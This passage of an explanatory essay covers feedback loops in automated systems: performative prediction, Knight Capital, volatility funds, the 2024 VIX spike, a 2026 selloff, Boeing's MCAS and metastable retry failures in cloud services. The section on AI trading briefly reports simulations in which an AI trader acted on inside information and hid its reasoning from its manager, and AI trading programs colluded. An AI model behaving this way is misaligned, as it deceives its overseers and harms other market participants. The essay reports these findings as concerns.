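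The ratio is disputed, however. According to *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud objected that the method biases the estimate by assuming each event's influence fades exponentially, when in real data it fades much more slowly. Filimonov and Sornette themselves later reviewed the pitfalls of such estimates. Even an undisputed ratio would cover price changes from every source, so it would not show how much one selling program had added.

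### Delay, accumulated error and missing limits

The two-line model leaves out delay, among other things that make real loops worse. In a loop with a positive gain, a longer delay slows the growth, but growth still begins when the gain passes one. The booksellers' programs took a day for each round. With hourly updates, their prices could have gone from $134.97 to the peak in a little over two days.

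Delay is more dangerous in a loop that is supposed to correct itself. An automatic shower valve might correct once a minute for the whole error shown on its thermometer. If the water is ten degrees too cold and the reading is current, one correction is enough. If the reading is a minute old, the valve makes the same correction twice, and the water becomes ten degrees too hot. The valve then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings never end. If the reading is two minutes old, the swings grow, from ten degrees too cold to twenty too hot and then forty too cold. The thermometer is accurate throughout, but its old readings are a poor guide to the current temperature.

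The selling program had a related problem, because a sale counted towards volume immediately, while buyers who wanted to keep the contract took longer to arrive.

A rule that adds up past errors can make the action grow even when the gain is zero. In the earlier example, the thermostat is set to 20°C and its sensor is stuck at 19. Heating does not change the reading, so b is zero and there is no feedback. A heater whose power is proportional to the error would run at a constant level. But many controllers also respond to the accumulated error, to remove small, persistent shortfalls. Suppose this one demands 20 watts for every degree-minute (one degree of error lasting one minute). After five hours, it has accumulated 300 degree-minutes and demands 6,000 watts.

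If the heater can supply only 2,000 watts, it reached its maximum after 100 minutes, and the total kept growing with no further effect on the room. Once someone repairs the sensor, it correctly reads 30°C, but the total falls by only ten degree-minutes each minute. If the room stays at 30°C, the heater runs at full power for another 20 minutes and switches off 10 minutes after that. During that half hour, the system is still acting on the old error even though the signal is correct. Engineers call this *integrator windup*, and a common remedy is to stop adding to the total while the heater is at its maximum.

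The model also has no upper limit on the action, and the booksellers' programs had none either. The 2010 selling program had no maximum speed, so its rate of selling could rise with volume without limit until it had finished. A limit stops the growth but doesn't correct the signal. With a ceiling of $200, bordeebook's price would have reached $200 two rounds after the reset and stayed there, at more than five times the price of the cheapest used copy.

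### When a model retrains on data that it has changed

Companies that regularly retrain their predictive models can create the same kind of loop. Suppose a bank's model rates some borrowers as likely to default. The bank charges them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the next model is trained on the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when repeated retraining converges to a stable model.

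In their framework, a model is a list of numbers called parameters, and each model, once in use, gives rise to its own distribution of data. Retraining means choosing the parameters with the lowest average *loss*, a measure of prediction error, on the data that the previous model produced. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Three constants govern whether the process reaches such a model:

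- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one has to shift the data to turn one distribution into the other.
- *Joint smoothness*, β, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes. Moving either the parameters or a data point by d changes the slope by at most βd.
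- *Strong convexity*, γ, is the least amount of curvature in the loss. If one pictures the loss as a bowl, its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom.

If the model changes by d, the data move by at most εd, and the slope of the average loss at the old lowest point changes by at most βεd. The slope of the loss changes by at least γ per unit of distance, so the new lowest point is at most βεd/γ from the old one. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the difference between two models by at most εβ/γ, which is a ceiling on the loop gain. The main result is that retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point if this ceiling is below one, meaning ε is smaller than γ/β. The guaranteed number of rounds contains the factor 1/(1 − εβ/γ), the same expression as the multiplier. Cutting the distance to the stable model to a hundredth takes at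 most about 10 rounds if the ceiling is 0.5, and about 47 if it is 0.9.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails if any of the conditions is dropped. If the loss is linear, a slight change in its slope can move its lowest point from one end of the permitted range to the other, so even a tiny sensitivity can make successive models jump between the two ends forever. These failures need not involve growth. In another example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained models alternate endlessly between predicting 1 and predicting 0.

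The condition is cautious, though, because it allows for the worst case at every step. In a simulation with 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. A variant that moved the model only one small step per round also settled when responses were weaker, although none of the response strengths tested met its theoretical condition. A formula determined the applicants' behaviour, so the simulation tests the mathematics rather than how real borrowers react.

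### Settling down in the wrong place

A gain below one guarantees that a loop will settle, but it may settle on a bad result. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on a visible feature and also on the prediction. If the feature's own effect is μ and the strength of the feedback is ε, the stable model gives the feature a weight of μ/(1 − ε), which applies the same multiplier as before. The model with the lowest loss on the data its own predictions produce gives it a weight of μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ at 0.2 and ε at 0.25, the stable weight is about 0.27 and the lowest-loss weight is 0.4. The more extreme model does better because it pushes the coin towards more predictable results. A lender's model could likewise lower its loss by making doubtful borrowers more certain to default, so a low loss is only a proxy for good lending.

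Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and lowest-loss models are close together when the loss is not too sensitive to changes in the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) argues that in many settings this sensitivity is so large that the guarantee no longer ensures the models are close. In some cases, the stable model has the highest loss of any model, and retraining can still converge on it.

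A more recent result deals with strong feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions, which people then watch for longer. He assumes that watch time has a stable part, such as the video's quality, plus b times the current prediction. In the notation of the two-line model, retraining gives

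next prediction = (stable part + b × current prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

where δ is a penalty on large predictions that the developers choose. The gain is b/(1 + δ), so a big enough penalty brings any positive b under control. The cost is that the penalty partly decides the answer. With a stable part of 1 and b at 1.2, predictions settle at about 3.3 if δ is 0.5 and about 0.45 if δ is 2.4. The *ranking* of the videos survives if promotion has the same effect on all of them, because the penalty then rescales every prediction equally. If promotion helps some videos more than others, the ranking can change too. The method also depends on there being a stable part. The booksellers' prices had none, and a penalty that brought their gain below one would have sent both prices towards zero.

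Hardt also shows how to measure the gain from three successive models by dividing the second change by the first. For readings of 100, 150 and 175, that is 25/50, or 0.5. This works only if the outside part stays constant. On 6 May 2010 other investors' selling changed from minute to minute, so the same calculation on the volume figures would have mixed their decisions with the program's effect.

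Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data respond to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks better because two networks with different parameters can make the same predictions. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) covers several models that affect each other's data, as the booksellers' programs did, and its condition is the same as the original one when there is only one model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that retraining can reach stability without any assumption about how the data respond, if the loss is strongly convex and the developers choose at random among the models trained so far. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) connects the gain to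 conformal prediction, a method of putting a range around each prediction that should contain the true value a chosen share of the time. It finds that the constant that governs convergence also determines whether such ranges can be valid.

The basic theory is harder to apply to a market, because it assumes an environment without memory. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the data in the theory respond to each model as if it were the first one used. In a market, the response to the next thousand contracts depends on how many buyers are left after the last thousand. This means b can rise during the episode, and a gain that starts safely below one may not stay below one.

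## Which other trading systems acted on signals that had failed?

The selling program of 6 May 2010 received a correct figure for trading volume, but the figure no longer meant what the program's users had assumed. Two years later, a program at the broker Knight Capital traded for 45 minutes because it never received a simpler figure, the number of shares it had already traded. Later cases involve measures of volatility and the price of collateral. Some of these are harder to call failures, because each system had an accurate reading and followed its rule, and the damage came from many systems doing so at once.

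### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its automated router, SMARS, took customers' orders (*parent* orders) and sent them to the exchanges as one or more smaller *child* orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

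The function, called Power Peg, also sent out child orders. A counter added up the shares traded, and Power Peg stopped once the total matched the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. It no longer did, but its code stayed on the servers. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. On 1 August, flagged orders that went to that server started Power Peg.

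The target was to fill each customer's order once, and the router used the running count as a proxy to decide when to stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS, so Power Peg acted as if nothing had been traded yet. This is the stuck-sensor case, with a loop gain of zero, so the total rose in a straight line instead of exponentially. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second and about 19,000 for each customer order. Unlike the 2010 program, which would have stopped after 75,000 contracts, Power Peg had no working end point.

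Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up over half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight limited how far an order's price could differ from the market price. These 212 orders were exempt because they arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction.

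Knight had better information throughout. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. At the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures less accurate. The account also held positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where the unwanted ones came from.

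Knight's technicians then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because the trouble had begun on the day of its release. Those servers also still held Power Peg, and further customer orders now activated it there. The episode ended only when Knight stopped sending orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when its output looked wrong, and no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The SEC believed a second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

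Knight had already had a similar, smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in a system after a weekend exercise. On Monday morning the system quoted prices based on that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not ask whether others might be relying on stale data.

### Volatility as a measure of risk

Knight's missing count was clearly a defect, but it is harder to say when volatility has failed as a signal, because it is a rough measure even when it works as intended. Investors want to know how much money a portfolio could lose. Nobody can observe that in advance, so a common proxy is *volatility*, the size of price swings. Investors can calculate it from recent prices or infer it from the prices of options, which are contracts that pay out if a share or index moves past a set level. The exchange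 company Cboe publishes the best-known options-based measure, the VIX, using options on the S&P 500.

Volatility-control funds turn this proxy into a rule. In its simplest form, the rule is

share of the fund invested in shares = desired volatility ÷ measured volatility

A fund that targets 10% volatility is fully invested when the market's volatility is 10% and sells half its shares if volatility rises to 20%. Other funds with the same rule sell too, and if their sales make prices swing more, they all measure higher volatility and sell again.

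Leveraged funds do not measure volatility, but they also sell after a fall. A triple-leveraged fund promises investors three times an index's return each day. With $100 of investors' money, it holds $300 of exposure to the index. If the index falls 5%, the fund loses $15, which leaves $85 of investors' money and $285 of exposure. Three times 85 is 255, so it has to sell $30 before the next day. In general,

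trade needed = L × (L − 1) × fund's assets × index's return

where L is the multiple that the fund promises. An inverse fund, which promises the opposite of the index's return, has an L of −1, so L × (L − 1) is 2. It too must sell after a fall and buy after a rise. Funds that bet in opposite directions therefore add to the same move, and since they usually trade near the close, they do so at about the same time.

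### The volatility funds of 5 February 2018

Some inverse funds and notes bet against volatility. They offered investors the opposite of the daily percentage change in the price of VIX futures, which are contracts on the future level of the VIX, so they made money as long as markets stayed calm. If the futures rise 50% in a day, a product that began with $100 has $50 left, but its bet against the futures has grown to $150. To reduce that bet to $50, in line with the money it has left, it must buy $100 of futures.

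On 5 February 2018 US shares fell about 4%, and the VIX rose from about 17 to about 37. Some exchange-traded products tied to VIX futures had to buy large quantities of them near the end of the day, in a market that was small relative to their orders. Their buying raised the price, and the higher price increased the amount they had to buy. The best known of these products, a Credit Suisse note with the ticker XIV, lost over 90% of its value, and the bank wound it up.

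The loop gain depended on the size of the products and the depth of the futures market. Suppose, for illustration, that inverse products hold $3 billion and that buying $1 billion of futures raises the price by 10%. A 10% rise makes the products buy 2 × $3 billion × 10%, or $0.6 billion, which raises the price by another 6%. The gain is then 0.6, and the loop multiplies the original rise by 2.5. If each $1 billion of buying raised the price by 17% instead, the gain would be slightly above one, so each rise would trigger a slightly larger one. Products that are fairly harmless in a deep market can therefore become ruinous if the market thins or if they grow after a few years of popularity.

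The proxy failed even though the rule worked as written. The futures price was supposed to reflect how much volatility investors expected, but for part of that day it also reflected the products' own purchases. This is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. The failure ended once the day's buying was done and very little was left in the products to adjust.

### The VIX spike of 5 August 2024

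In early August 2024, weak US economic news unsettled markets in which many investors had borrowed to trade. *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (2024), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the role of *carry trades*. Investors in these trades borrow in a currency with low interest rates and invest the money where returns are higher. The bulletin roughly estimates that carry trades totalled ¥40 trillion ($250 billion) before markets fell.

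Before the US share market opened on Monday 5 August, the VIX reached 65.7, 180% above its previous close. *Pre-market trades blamed for record Vix surge*, an article on Risk.net, calls this the biggest one-day spike in the index's 30-year history. By the end of the day it had fallen to 38.57. Judged by the size of the spike, the morning looked worse than any day of the 2008 financial crisis, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly the market calmed down.

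Todorov and Vilkov, in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, another BIS bulletin, trace much of the spike to the way Cboe calculates the index. For each option, the formula uses the midpoint between the best price a buyer is offering and the best price a seller will accept, rather than the price of an actual trade. Suppose those prices are $1.00 and $1.20, so the midpoint is $1.10. A nervous dealer who does not want to trade much before the market opens might lower the buying price to $0.90 and raise the selling price to $2.50. The midpoint is now $1.70, or 55% higher, though nobody has paid that much for the option. If the buying price had fallen as much as the selling price rose, the midpoint would not have changed. Todorov and Vilkov think this uneven widening, which was strongest in put options (which pay out when the index falls), probably played a key role. They also conclude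 that exchange-traded funds linked to the VIX, the type of product behind the events of 2018, were unlikely to be the main cause.

Cboe disputed this and defended its method, according to Global Trading's *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market* (2024) reports that, a week after the event, Cboe had already accepted that thin trading before the opening contributed to the jump, but considered the jump justified by investors' growing fear. Cboe owns the index and so has a reason to defend it, but the two positions overlap a good deal. The VIX had closed at about 23.5 on the Friday, so it rose by about 42 points and then gave back 27 of them within the day. The remaining 15 points suggest that a substantial part of the fear was real. The 27 points can't all be counted as error, because some investors may have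 become less afraid during the day.

The proxy probably did fail for a few hours, since a dealer's reluctance to quote looked the same in the index as an investor's fear of a crash. There is much less evidence that this failure led to escalation. Traders who had bet on calm markets rushed to close their positions before the opening, according to Risk.net, and this may have pushed option prices up further. But no one has shown that a large group of automated systems sold shares because the VIX stood at 66 instead of, say, 45. The first BIS bulletin finds that forced selling and higher margin requirements amplified the wider market fall. Margin, the deposit that a lender or exchange demands against a risky position, tends to rise with volatility, so investors may have to sell when prices are already falling, which can push prices down further even when the volatility readings are accurate.

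### The falls of November 2026

On Tuesday 3 November 2026 the Democratic Party won control of both houses of the US Congress. Share prices rose on Wednesday. On Thursday investors sold because they thought the new Congress might slow the construction of AI data centres. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% that day and the Philadelphia index of chip makers fell 12%, the second-largest drop in its history, according to McGeever in *Trading Day*, a Reuters column. The VIX opened at 16.6 and closed at 28.18, according to Ahmed, Sen and colleagues in *Phones 'explode' on Wall Street as 'steamroller' shows up for the AI trade*, also from Reuters.

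Rule-based sellers did not start the fall. The Greek business site ot.gr, drawing on Bloomberg, reconstructs the order of events. Private investors sold in the first half-hour, hedge funds and ordinary fund managers followed, and the mechanical selling came after that. Analysts at banks and research firms estimated how much of it there was:

| Seller | What the rule does | Estimated selling |
|---|---|---|
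| Leveraged and inverse funds | Restores a fixed multiple of the index at the close | $47 billion (Nomura) or $57 billion (Morgan Stanley) |
| Volatility-control funds | Holds fewer shares when volatility rises | $61 billion, with $25 billion from the day before still in progress (Nomura) |
| Trend-following funds | Sells when prices fall below certain levels | $13 billion of index futures (Vanda Research) |
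| Option dealers | Adjusts the hedge against options they have traded | $7 billion for each further 1% fall (Nomura) |

These are model estimates, not records of trades, and they cannot simply be added together because some of the selling would be spread over several days. Nomura forecast its figure for leveraged funds before the close and called it the second-largest in data going back to July 2006. Morgan Stanley's figure, which the Chinese financial portal 金融界 relayed in *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026), is the largest in a record that begins in 2007. Both figures are at least three times the $15.5 billion Nomura estimate for one bad day in September 2022 that Forexlive quotes in *There has to be a front-run trade with this* (2022).

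The $25 billion of selling left over from Wednesday followed a day of gains. The usual measures of volatility treat large rises and large falls alike, so a strong rally can also lead a volatility-control fund to sell. Someone worried about losing money doesn't see a rally as a risk, so in this respect volatility is a poor proxy for risk even when the measure is working properly.

The dealers' figure allows a rough check on the strength of the loop. If dealers sell another $7 billion for each 1% fall, the gain reaches one only if $7 billion of selling lowers the market by 1%. Leveraged funds may have added about as much, since $47 billion divided by the 6.4% fall in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 is about $7 billion per 1%, though this is approximate because many of them follow other indices. Together, the two groups would sell about $14 billion per 1%. US shares lost $3.7 trillion in value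 that day, according to ot.gr, or roughly $840 billion for each 1% fall in the S&P 500. For a runaway fall, each dollar the two groups sold would therefore have had to remove about $60 of market value. That seems too much for a market with a normal number of buyers, but institutional investors had stepped back that day, and each sale probably had a larger effect than usual. The gain was most likely above zero and well below one, so the selling made a large fall larger. Prices began to recover on Friday.

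Other traders who knew the rules may have increased the effect. The analysts whom Ahmed and colleagues cite attributed part of Thursday's fall to investors who sold early because they expected mechanical selling later. Forexlive had suspected the same in 2022. The net effect of early selling is not obvious. It lowers the index and so increases the amount that leveraged funds must sell, but anyone who sold early in order to buy back at the close is then buying when the funds need buyers.

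Investors soon put more money into the same products. Sanyal reports in *Nvidia Crisis Fails to Stop ETF Buying Frenzy* that two triple-leveraged funds, one for chip makers and one for the Nasdaq 100, took in about $3.5 billion in the five trading days to 10 November. By the formula above, this inflow adds about $210 million of selling for every 1% their indices fall.

US shares fell again in the week before 23 November, by 8%. Urbahn (2026), in *Market Risk-Off*, a commentary from the German bank Berenberg, states that the jump in volatility forced funds that invest by formula to cut risk across all their holdings. Gold and copper lost almost 10% in the same week. He estimates that trend-following funds sold about $57 billion of shares over the month, but he thinks sentiment was the main cause of the fall and technical selling added to it. His figures, like Nomura's, are a bank's estimates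 for its clients. But the fall in gold, which investors often buy for safety, is what we would expect if funds were selling whatever they held because a single measure of risk had risen.

In the November episodes, the rules mostly worked as designed on a shared signal. A leveraged fund aims to deliver a multiple of the day's return, the index really had fallen, and the fund sold the amount its formula required. The volatility-control funds also had a correct reading, since prices really were swinging more. Their proxy would have failed only to the extent that their own sales caused the swings, and none of the estimates isolates that share. By contrast, the reading itself was doubtful in August 2024, though few systems are known to have acted on it, and in February 2018 the products' own buying distorted the reading they then acted on.

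### A dollar token at 65 cents

On 10 October 2025, crypto prices collapsed after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions, according to widely quoted counts. The dispute that followed was largely about how one exchange, Binance, valued a token called USDe.

The company Ethena issues USDe, a token it aims to keep worth one dollar by holding other crypto assets and hedging them with futures. Binance let customers use USDe as collateral for loans, and estimated whether the collateral would cover a loan from the token's price in its own order book. On 10 October that price fell to about 65 cents, while USDe stayed close to a dollar in the main markets elsewhere. Arbitrageurs would normally have closed the gap, but in the turmoil too few were able or willing to.

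Suppose a customer has borrowed $800 against 1,000 USDe, and the exchange sells the collateral if its value drops below $880. The loan is safe while the tokens are priced at a dollar each, but at 65 cents they count as only $650, so the exchange sells them. If it sells them into the same thin order book, the price falls further and the next customer's collateral drops below the limit. As with the heater and the fan, the forced sale lowers the reading that led to it. The cycle ends when outside buyers arrive or no collateral is left to sell.

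The token could be redeemed for about a dollar, so its price of 65 cents in the lender's own market was a very poor measure of whether customers could repay. The price was arguably still an accurate measure of what the lender would get if it had to sell immediately and only in that market. Waiting an hour would probably have recovered more money than selling.

By Binance's timeline, the fall in USDe's price cannot have caused the main collapse, because the general fall reached its lowest point at about 21:20 UTC, and USDe and two other tokens lost their normal value on Binance only after 21:36. Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, made the same point about timing and added that the USDe price had broken down only on Binance, while forced sales happened on many exchanges. Star Xu, the founder of the exchange OKX, blamed Binance's promotion of USDe, which in his view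 had encouraged customers to treat a risky token like cash and to borrow against it repeatedly. None of the three was neutral, since Binance and OKX are rivals and Dragonfly had invested in Ethena.

The argument from timing is strong because anyone can check it against exchanges' public price records, and it rules out the USDe price as the trigger. Xu could still be right about the build-up of borrowing, because that concerns how fragile the market was beforehand. Customers still lost collateral after 21:36. Binance paid more than $280 million in compensation to users affected by the false prices, and said it would include the tokens' redemption value in its price calculation from then on.

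### AI-driven trading on common signals

The automated systems in these cases followed simple, fixed rules. Central banks have become concerned that AI models could produce the same crowding in a less visible way. A regulator can look up what a triple-leveraged fund will do after a 5% fall, but would find it much harder to learn in advance that a hundred firms' models will all sell in response to the same news.

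In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and amplify shocks, and that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, has published a similar warning from its scientific advisers about models that react to a shock in the same way. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports the advisers' warning and a speech in Frankfurt by Christine Lagarde, who chairs the ESRB and heads the European Central Bank.

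Lagarde also cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers said they allowed AI to make investment recommendations or trades autonomously or semi-autonomously. The figure depends on what firms were willing to report, and it doesn't measure how much money those managers control. It also covers only asset managers, so it is no guide to high-frequency firms.

The other findings she cited come from simulations. In one, an AI model in the role of a trader acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. In another, AI trading programs in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating with each other. Both raise concerns about what such programs might do, but neither tested herding on a shared signal. Collusion also differs from a crash because programs that collude reach an outcome that benefits them, whereas the sellers in a crash mostly hurt each other.

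Official reports from November 2026 describe actual market stress but do not attribute it to AI trading. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that known weaknesses amplified some market moves since July, while the effects on other markets remained limited. In government bonds, for example, hedge funds that had borrowed heavily and used similar strategies reduced their positions together. The report discusses AI largely as something investors had bet on and as a growing source of cyber and operational risk. The Bank says recent incidents show how hard it is to control AI agents, both singly and in groups, but it does not describe any of those incidents as a trading accident.

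The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside technology providers. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises a study in the same review, which found that firms could share a risk by using the same AI technology, even if one used it for credit scoring and another for managing portfolios. If an outage at a shared provider stopped many firms' systems at once, the remedy would be a backup. But if the models shared a flaw in how they interpret a signal, all the systems would keep running, much as Knight's router did, and a backup from the same provider would have the same flaw.

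## Where has it happened outside finance?

Outside finance, the best-documented cases of automated systems escalating their actions in response to a failed signal come from an airliner's flight software and from cloud computing. Researchers have also predicted this escalation in police patrols, though mostly from models. A widely used health-care algorithm relied on an equally poor proxy but did not escalate.

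### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea about eleven minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a false reading from one sensor caused a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down.

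The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward, which changes how it handles at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing at too high an angle loses lift, or stalls, and US rules require the control column to become harder to pull as the aircraft nears a stall. The MAX's column would have been too easy to pull, so MCAS made it harder by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop. The target was the right resistance near a stall, and the proxy was the measured angle of attack. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one.

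One false reading led to repeated MCAS commands, according to the final review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). A single command moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full command took about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, so if the reading was still high, the pilots' correction triggered a new command five seconds later. Each new command moved the stabilizer by a further fixed amount, however far it had already moved.

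The day before the crash, mechanics had replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left sensor with one that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. It read about 21 degrees too high, at one point showing 18 degrees while the right sensor showed minus 3. The sensor still responded to the aircraft's movements, but its error was so large that lowering the nose did not end the automatic nose-down commands, much as the heating could not warm the thermostat in the strong draught enough to shut off.

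The flight recorder shows about 26 automatic nose-down commands in the last six and a half minutes. The captain corrected most of the first 21 in full, keeping the stabilizer between about 4.5 and 6.3 units on the trim scale, where a lower number means more nose-down. He then asked the first officer to take over. The next command lasted eight seconds and took the setting from 5.4 to 3.4, and the first officer corrected for only one second. After three more commands and a few short corrections, the setting was 0.3. By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The commands were no stronger than before, but they accumulated because the corrections no longer cancelled them.

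Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening. They switched off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS, and reached their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could deal with it, and in November 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure. The second crash, four months later, showed that this conclusion was wrong. Before the Lion Air crash, neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had mentioned MCAS. The warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display. In its final review, the FAA required that safety after such a failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

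In Boeing's redesign, the flight computers compare both sensors and block MCAS if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, about a quarter of the Lion Air error. Boeing set the limit wide enough to allow for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage. The comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong, but the aircraft rarely needs MCAS, so the crew can keep flying without it.

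If both sensors had the same error, the comparison would not detect it, and safety would depend on the other changes. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle rises above the threshold, and the trim switch no longer resets it. The reading must also pass from low to high after the pilots retract the flaps, so a sensor that has read high since take-off should not trigger MCAS at all. Finally, according to Boeing's *737 Updates*, the software never moves the stabilizer further than the pilot can counteract with the control column alone.

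### Retries that keep an overload going

A program that sends a request to a server and gets no answer within a set time will usually send it again. It takes the missing answer as a sign that the request was lost. Retrying works well if the network has dropped a message or a server has crashed. But if the server is only slow, the original request is still in its queue, and the retry makes the queue longer.

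*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named the failures that can result. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary shock puts a system into a bad state that continues after the shock ends. Drawing on years of experience running large systems, Bronson and colleagues found such failures much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simple case. In each time step, a server can process 35 messages and its clients make 30 new requests. The clients resend any request that goes unanswered for four steps, and again every four steps after that.

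Suppose a server can process 35 messages a step and receives 30 new requests a step. If a burst of traffic leaves 100 messages in the queue, a new request waits about three steps, no client resends anything, and the server clears the queue in 20 steps. If the burst leaves 400 messages, a new request waits more than 11 steps, and its client resends it after four steps and again after eight. The same 30 new requests a step now produce 90 messages a step, far more than the server can process. The queue grows, the waits get longer, and each request produces still more retries. In ordinary operation no request waits long enough for a retry, so an engineer who measured the loop gain on a quiet day would get zero.

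Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that these failures come from how the parts of the system interact. They object that earlier work, which treats the failures as overload that sustains itself, describes the symptoms but not the cause. The client resends its request to get an answer, and the server handles requests in the order they arrive. Each behaviour is reasonable alone, as with the two booksellers' pricing programs, but together they keep the server busy with duplicates of requests it has already answered.

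Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that changing the order of work is a better response to an overload than the usual one of turning some users away. If the server keeps original requests in a separate queue and handles them first, it answers all 30 at once, they generate no retries, and the spare capacity goes to the backlog. *Exponential backoff*, in which a client waits longer before each further retry, also ends the failure in their simulation, but some requests take longer. Limiting the number of retries does not by itself remove the problem. Their model is very small and assumes a queue of unlimited length, so the exact thresholds would not carry over to a real service.

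In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues identified 21 metastable failures among more than 600 public incident reports. Retries sustained over half of them, and the outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, set off about 45%, and surges in load set off about 35%. Companies choose which incidents to report publicly, so 21 in 600 is not an estimate of how common these failures are.

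The danger is hard to find in advance because a large service has too many settings to test. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes narrowing the search with mathematical models of queues, then using simulations and emulated services to find the conditions in which a service is vulnerable.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. In October 2025, its data centres in Northern Virginia had an outage of more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes a series of failures.

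The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, when the network address record of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, became empty. Several copies of one program keep these records up to date. One copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, but long delays kept it from applying the list until after another copy had installed a much newer one. The delayed copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one, and a clean-up process deleted the old list along with every address in it. The first check was correct when the program made it, but the program did not repeat it before applying the list.

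Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but AWS still could not start new virtual machines, the rented computers on which customers run their programs. A management system can start new machines on a physical server only if it holds a current *lease*, a kind of regular check-in, with that server, and many leases had expired. The system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 a.m. engineers restricted incoming work and restarted parts of the management system, which emptied its queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., about three hours after the original fault had gone. This sequence closely matches the metastable pattern.

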